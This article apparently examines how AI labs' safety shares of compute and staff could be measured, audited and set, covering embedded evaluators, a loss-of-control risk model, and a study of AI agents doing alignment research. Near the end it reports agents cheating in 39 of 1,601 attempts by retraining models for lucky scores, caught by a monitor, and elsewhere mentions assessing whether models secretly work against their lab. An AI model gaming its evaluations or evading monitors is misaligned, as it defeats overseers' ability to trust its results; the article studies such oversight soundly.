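| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% |

The last row covers customer conversations that the lab later uses to train its models. Dean and Larsen add it to capability research, which brings the capability total to 66%.

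The safety share depends on whether safeguard classifiers count as safety and on what total the lab uses. If all of the non-capabilities research is about safety, the invented lab could choose among five figures:

| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share without idle chips | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 4% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Research and safeguard classifiers | 8% | 8.6% | Doesn't apply |

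Leaving out the idle chips means dividing by 93 instead of 100. The research total is 68, with 64 for capability and 4 for everything else. Dividing 4 by 68 gives 5.9%, which is close to Anthropic's 6%, but only by coincidence, and Anthropic has a looser rule for dual-purpose work.

A looser rule for what counts as safety would change the invented lab's figures much more than the idle chips do. If a tenth of its capability research also made models safer, and the lab counted that work as safety, its safety share would rise by 6.4 points. With safeguards included and idle chips left out, the share would then be 15.5%, nearly four times the lowest figure in the table.

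Idle chips affect a lab's figures more when the lab is growing quickly. They include spares for replacing broken chips, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in use. If the invented lab took a large delivery and idle chips rose from 7% to 20% of its total, research that doesn't improve capabilities would fall from 4% to 3.4% of all compute, even though nobody had cut it. It would still use 4.3% of the chips in use, so that share is the better guide to the lab's priorities.

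### Publishing and checking the split

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish the split every two weeks. That would answer the objection that Anthropic's figure covers only a single week. Competitors would also learn more about a lab's plans. A lab worried about this could show its auditor the figures every two weeks and publish an average later.

Each report would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be chosen, so a lab couldn't hide one huge capability project among hundreds of tiny safety projects.

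An auditor using this sample would be more likely to find large errors than small ones. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities went to capability research, the chance that none of the 30 draws would include it is about 4% (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). If only a fiftieth did, the chance is about 55%. Even when the sample includes such a project, somebody has to recognise it from the lab's own description.

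Dean and Larsen want labs to publish how they divide staff and computing power in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a stronger law. They expect that a chief executive and board who could be liable for the figures would have them checked carefully inside the company before publication. But executives might still lie, staff might hide work from their own leaders, and people might pursue a good number rather than what it was supposed to measure.

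A third-party auditor would verify each report. One basic check is whether the log is complete. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025 implies about 400 million H100-hours every two weeks. If the logged jobs and idle time came to only 380 million, 5% of the hours would be missing, more than all the non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example.

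The auditor would also have to check how the lab sorted its jobs, and could do this without reading every entry. The auditor could draw 1,000 chip-hours at random from the whole log, look up the job each belongs to and decide whether it was safety work. If safety work's true share of chip-hours is 6%, the estimate from this sample will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points of it.

AI models could help the auditor decide which jobs are safety research, but their answers can be unreliable. When METR and Ryan Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Classifying jobs is probably easier than reconstructing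 an attack by hundreds of agents, but a person would still need to check a sample of the decisions.

### How accurate would the audit be?

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would then have a strong reason to misreport. The main dangers are that a lab would put capability research in the wrong category or use outside compute without declaring it. They think an audit with additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if labs tried hard to get around the audit.

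The incentive to misreport would depend on the rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models and none on research. A lab that secretly kept training under that rule could gain a big lead over competitors who obeyed. Labs have less reason to cheat if they are only publishing the share of their resources that goes to safety, since exaggerating it gains them some good publicity.

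An error of 6% is small for Dean and Larsen's purpose. In their example of a slowdown, the lab cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises customer use to 51%. If the 6% means six percentage points of the lab's compute, which is the natural reading, an auditor could easily detect the 46-point drop in capability research.

The same error would be as large as many safety shares. If an audit put safety research at 4% of the invented lab's compute, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, or roughly 4% of its total compute, so it would be similarly uncertain. An audit accurate enough to catch a lab breaking a slowdown agreement might not show whether the lab had doubled its safety research or nearly abandoned it.

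An auditor could get a much better answer by asking a narrower question, such as whether safety received *at least* 4%. The auditor would then need to examine only the jobs that the lab claims as safety, which are a small part of the log. Undeclared compute elsewhere would hardly matter. If the lab secretly used another 6% on top of its declared total, a safety share of 4% would fall only to 3.8%. The auditor would still have to decide which jobs count as safety, but could look closely at all the big ones.

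### What will the embedded evaluators check?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to that of its own staff. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would bring them in, and Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's plan covers how it divides its computing power, but the first phase of OpenAI's does not. Neither company has listed the number of safety staff among the items covered.

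Anthropic wants evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor "key metrics such as the ones in this piece", including its compute split. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. If the evaluators can see the job records and the rule for sorting them, outsiders could learn whether the 6% figure is sound.

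Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is a problem, though, because the two companies do other business together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture might do an honest job, but a favourable result would convince few sceptics. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

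Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Anthropic's safety research already seems to use more than $700 million of compute a year, based on its 6% share and the company's spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could therefore reach $1 billion without spending anything extra, unless the money is for something narrower. An auditor would need to know which spending counts toward the total, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

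METR's review of how fast Anthropic is developing AI shows some of what an outside group can learn. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR takes no payment for such work, though labs give it free use of their models. Anthropic redacted many details but let METR publish its main finding, that the pace of development had roughly doubled in a year.

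Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up. Publishing the percentage of compute used for safety would reveal much less. The review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, but those evaluators could handle compute the same way, by reading the private job log and publishing that percentage.

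### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will investigate whether the company's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch those that don't.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
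| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to internal models and systems |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model and of its training and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents |

None of the four is assigned to check how many people work on safety or how many chips they get. Their assessments may well be more useful than a headcount, because a lab with many safety researchers may still have a model that deceives them. But the assessments won't help outsiders estimate the share of staff and computing power that OpenAI gives to safety. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, adds that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.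 Such a check might have covered its old compute promise.

The assessments are also short and narrow. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's six-week pilot covers only the alignment tests OpenAI runs after a model's main training, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two plan another assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is more relevant to whether safety staff have any influence.

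Altman had promised "employee-like access", and many safety researchers say this arrangement doesn't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US public radio network NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet.

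Some of these limits would matter less for a compute audit. The auditor would mostly need the job log and someone to explain it, not years of Slack messages. Access to employees would still help, because a researcher may know that a job listed as a safety test was part of training the next model.

Auditors should want the rule in Apollo's terms that lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. The terms for interviews are worse, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

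### What would a check on staff need?

A staff audit would start from the payroll, as a compute audit starts from the job log. The auditor would check that the payroll matches the company's total headcount (Anthropic, for example, has published a figure of about 5,300) and then decide how to treat contractors and temporary fellows. The lab would classify each person under a written definition, with ethics staff in a separate category. The auditor would see the names but publish only the totals.

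Some labs already have more detailed records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks in Safety and Alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The company hired new people, and existing researchers moved to this work, especially after the Hugging Face attack. Safety and Alignment had the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

That growth is encouraging, but it doesn't measure safety's share of OpenAI's research. If all research grew by 40% over the same months, safety could have gone from 10% of the work to 12.6%, but if all research also grew by 77%, safety's share didn't change. An auditor would need the number of workweeks in every research area, and would have to ask what "documented" means, since a team that keeps better records could seem to grow without doing any more work.

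An auditor who checked only job titles would miss people whose work has changed. Suppose a lab with 5,300 employees reports that 400 of them, or 7.5%, work on safety. The auditor interviews 60 of the 400, chosen at random, and finds that 12 spend most of their time on something else, which suggests that only about 320 of the 400 work mainly on safety. The auditor also interviews 200 of the other 4,900 employees and finds two whose main job is safety, which suggests about 49 more. The corrected total is about 369, or 7% of staff.

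The second sample is too small to give a precise estimate. Finding two people among 200 is consistent with anything from about six to 175 safety staff among the 4,900. A short questionnaire to everyone outside the safety teams would narrow that range and identify product engineers who spend part of their week on safety. The auditor could then check some of the answers against recent work. Repeating this several times a year, without warning, would be better because a lab couldn't improve the result by moving people into safety work for a week.

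AI agents make any headcount harder to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked at Anthropic in August 2026. If safety staff made up 5% of employees at a lab with that ratio and directed 10% of the agents' hours, safety would get 9.3% of all the hours that people and agents work. If they directed only 2% of the agents' hours, safety would get 2.4% of the total.

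An auditor should count staff time and computing power separately, since agents' hours already appear in the compute log and adding them to staff hours would count them twice. People's time is also a separate limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A safety team with three people and thousands of agents could run many tests but have nobody free to think about the results.

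The hardest part would be getting honest answers from staff. Employees would have to talk to the auditor without a manager present, and the auditor would have to be free to publish the combined results without the lab's approval. Under Apollo's interview terms, if a safety researcher said she had spent the past six months on a product launch, Apollo might be unable to publish that. thezvi notes that OpenAI has just fired three safety staff, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Before agreeing to an interview, their former colleagues would probably want a written guarantee that they could speak to an auditor.

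## How large should the safety share be?

An audit could show whether a lab gives safety 5% or 25% of its compute, but not which figure is better. Nobody has measured how much safety work is enough. The published proposals are based on judgement or made-up scenarios, and the shares they propose are of different totals.

### A third of research budgets

The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper, whose 25 authors include three winners of computing's Turing Award, asks large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third" of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

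The safety share is a fraction of research spending, which excludes the cost of serving customers. It can pay for people as well as chips. It can also pay for ethics staff, because the paper's list of neglected research includes reducing bias, along with interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities.

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies put far more resources into making AI more powerful than into making it safe. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They think that training bigger models won't solve safety problems by itself. Researchers have done so little work on many of these problems that more money could make a real difference.

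These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the right share is a third rather than a fifth or a half. The paper describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. But if a lab spent $1 billion of a $3 billion research budget on safety and the rest on capability research, capability research would get twice as much.

A lab that resembles Anthropic, which devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third. If research takes two-thirds of a lab's compute, a third of research compute is 22% of the total.

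### Minimum shares of all compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed in August 2026 that the US government require labs to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. In its example, 70% of all compute would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research that the lab publishes, leaving 5% for capability research.

The main aim of the 25% figure is to slow capability research. The lab would have to use the freed chips for something else, and safety research is one of the more useful options. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much compute safety research needs.

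The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing limits this tight starting around the time AI can do all of a lab's software engineering. Before that, it wants a trial with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

Under this proposal, auditors would check that the lab had published the code and results of each job, without having to decide whether it was safety or capability research. A lab that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The minimum share would start at around 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to capability research. It would rise once the rules seemed to work. A lab could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

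Publication could make the research less useful, though. A lab won't want to run safety experiments on its newest code if it has to publish that code. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, but labs could use any exception to hide capability research. Even honest safety research would help competitors a little. In its forecasts, the group assumes that the published work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, in effect doubling the 5% the lab has left for capability research.

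### A model of the trade-off

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether customers or capability researchers should give up the chips that go to safety. Gan models a single lab during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything.

The lab initially devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If the shares stay fixed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

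The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share slows it to about 71% of its previous speed. The lab would then finish about four months late, and the delay would be longer if its total compute weren't growing.

The catastrophe in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Risk accumulates with each month the lab has a dangerous AI system and with each increase in capability. Slowing down adds months of exposure but doesn't change how far capability has to rise. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion, so knowledge gained early does more good. If H is the total risk over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

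A regulator then chooses the shares that make this probability as low as possible, within two limits:

- Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.
- No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

The value of the service also rises with the square root of compute, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% reduces the value they receive by 11.5% (1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45)). If the lab moves that compute to safety and keeps the new shares throughout, safety gets 14.8% of all compute and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

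The regulator can do better by moving much of the safety work to the beginning. Early on, the lab has fewer chips and weaker models, so customers lose less from each percentage point that it moves. All three plans that change the shares cost customers the same 11.5%:

| Plan | Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 58% |
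| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51% |

Gan also runs the model with a lower starting probability of catastrophe, 25%, which the twelve-stage plan reduces to 14%. Total risk, H, falls by about 49% in both cases.

### How much of this is an assumption?

Gan chose the model's inputs to match other people's judgements. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that careful regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then works out how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to help that much. The twelve-stage plan would bring the risk to 43% if the pause lowered it to 30% instead, or to 58% if the pause lowered it only to 50%.

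The result is even more sensitive to the productivity of safety research, with the underlying dangers held fixed. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, catastrophe is 98% likely with no change in the shares and still 97% likely when safety gets a constant 14.5%. The model assumes that safety research works fairly well, so a lab can't use the model to find out whether it does.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, that the rival never reacts, and that a regulator can monitor how the lab uses its chips and enforce rules on that use. He describes the numbers as results of a conditional scenario, not estimates of the real risk, so a lab can't use them to say that tripling its safety share would make a catastrophe 17 percentage points less likely.

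### Should customers or capability research pay?

In the baseline, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces risk 25% more than moving a point from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But slower progress also delays when the lab can finish its capability research and give the chips used for it to customers. If customers could use those chips immediately, they lose a lot from the delay.

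The less harmful source of chips therefore depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use at the end of the takeoff period. If they could use more than about 64%, they should give up the chips. If they could use less, some chips should come from capability research. Capability research should contribute in either case when customers can tolerate losing about 30% or more of their service, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

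The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. If the share is above about 64%, which is coincidentally the same figure as before, slowing capability research is the better choice regardless of what customers could use later. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic should take any extra safety compute from capability research.

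That conclusion is less secure than it looks, as Gan partly acknowledges, because the 73% includes free users and safety research. Without them, the share was between 62% and 69%, so it could be above or below the cutoff. The conclusion also depends on the model's assumption about how customers value extra service, and nobody has measured that well.

### Should the share be fixed?

A fixed share of compute could give safety researchers more chips than they can use well. A quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 2,500 for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found. Some safety research needs expertise more than chips, and a lab might run large experiments just to meet its quota.

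A share of the budget avoids this problem because the lab can spend the money on salaries. A share of compute can avoid it if the lab is allowed to donate the compute it doesn't need, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

A target also gives labs a reason to relabel capability research as safety. Dean and Larsen point out that this can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Their strict rule for dual-purpose work would prevent most of this relabeling, but it would also exclude real safety work. Publication deters relabeling less when nobody else can use the result, as with a faster way to run one lab's own model.

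But even a target that labs partly evade could be useful. Suppose a lab raises its reported safety share from 6% to 33%, and four-fifths of the increase is relabeled capability research. Its real safety share would still nearly double, to about 11%. The danger is that the public would believe the real share was 33%.

Another objection is that good projects may run out. Gan's model includes a mild version of this, in which half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% makes learning 21% faster. Raising it to 40%, eight times the original share, makes learning only 91% faster than at 5%. The curve is an assumption, but some slowdown is likely in any field. Bengio and colleagues would presumably reply that safety research is still so neglected that many good projects remain. A lab could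 test this by raising the share gradually and checking whether the additional projects are worthwhile.

A fixed share will also be too high at some times and too low at others. In Gan's model, safety spending should be highest early on. The AI Futures Project worries more about the later part of the takeoff period, when the models are most dangerous and could also help most with safety research. It criticises fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes at lower capability levels.

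The disagreement depends largely on how much better AI models become at safety research. In Gan's model, raising safety's share relative to the customers' share could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the takeoff period. It is hard to say how likely that is, but AI agents are already doing some safety research.

Some proposals would avoid fixed shares. IFP, a US think tank, suggests that labs move compute and staff to safety or to customers only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself, for example by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A lab under such a limit would have a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a safer design that costs more. A compute share would not reward either step. But assessors would have to judge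 the risk, and labs would press them to find little of it. Auditors can check a compute share more objectively.

Another advantage of a fixed share is that a lab can commit to it before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety research didn't also improve capabilities, the best single compromise share was never more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the best constant share for that version. In the other three, at the 11.5% limit, it was up to 5.9 points worse. Safety research that also improves capabilities therefore makes a target harder to set, as well as harder to measure.

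On balance, a minimum that starts low and rises is easier to defend than one permanent figure. A lab could still exceed it when it had good projects or its models became more dangerous.

### Can compute replace safety staff?

If AI agents can do safety research, a lab could use far more compute for it without hiring more people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether agents can do this work in August 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellows programme. The researchers gave Claude agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and social bias.

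Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% scored 50%. The agents tried to raise the score across three to five tests at once. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

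The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for reducing seven of the ten behaviours from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

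The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some will score well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

In a fairer test of whether the agents needed human guidance, 30 runs began with a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than one researcher working for eight hours, though the agents' figures exclude the cost of the chips used to train and test the models.

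All ten selected methods also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. These models still passed because the check could reliably detect only larger drops. A company might not accept such a loss in a product.

In a smaller trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours, close to the released version's 72%. So the approach may work on commercial models, but the trial covered only one model and behaviours that Anthropic already knew how to test.

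The agents need a test that measures whether they are succeeding. People chose the ten problems and checked examples from each test by hand before the agents began. If a new model misbehaves in a way nobody has noticed, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower and more expensive.

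Somebody also has to check the agents' work. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, the agent trained the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The agents wrote a short paper explaining each method. At an hour per paper, one person would need 40 working weeks to read and check all 1,601.

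Compute can therefore replace some safety staff, mainly those who try many solutions to a problem that already has a good test. But this doesn't yet justify giving safety a quarter of a lab's chips. The 1,601 attempts would need only about 800 chip-hours of training if each took half an hour on a single chip, though testing the best methods on the largest models would need far more.

Safety headcount would also mean something different at a lab that relies on agents. Since a few people could direct thousands of experiments, headcount would indicate less about how much research the lab does than about how many people it has to choose problems, check the agents' work and object to a release. A lab that cut its safety staff from 100 to 50 and gave the remaining staff more agents might fix known problems faster, but it would have half as many people looking for new ones.
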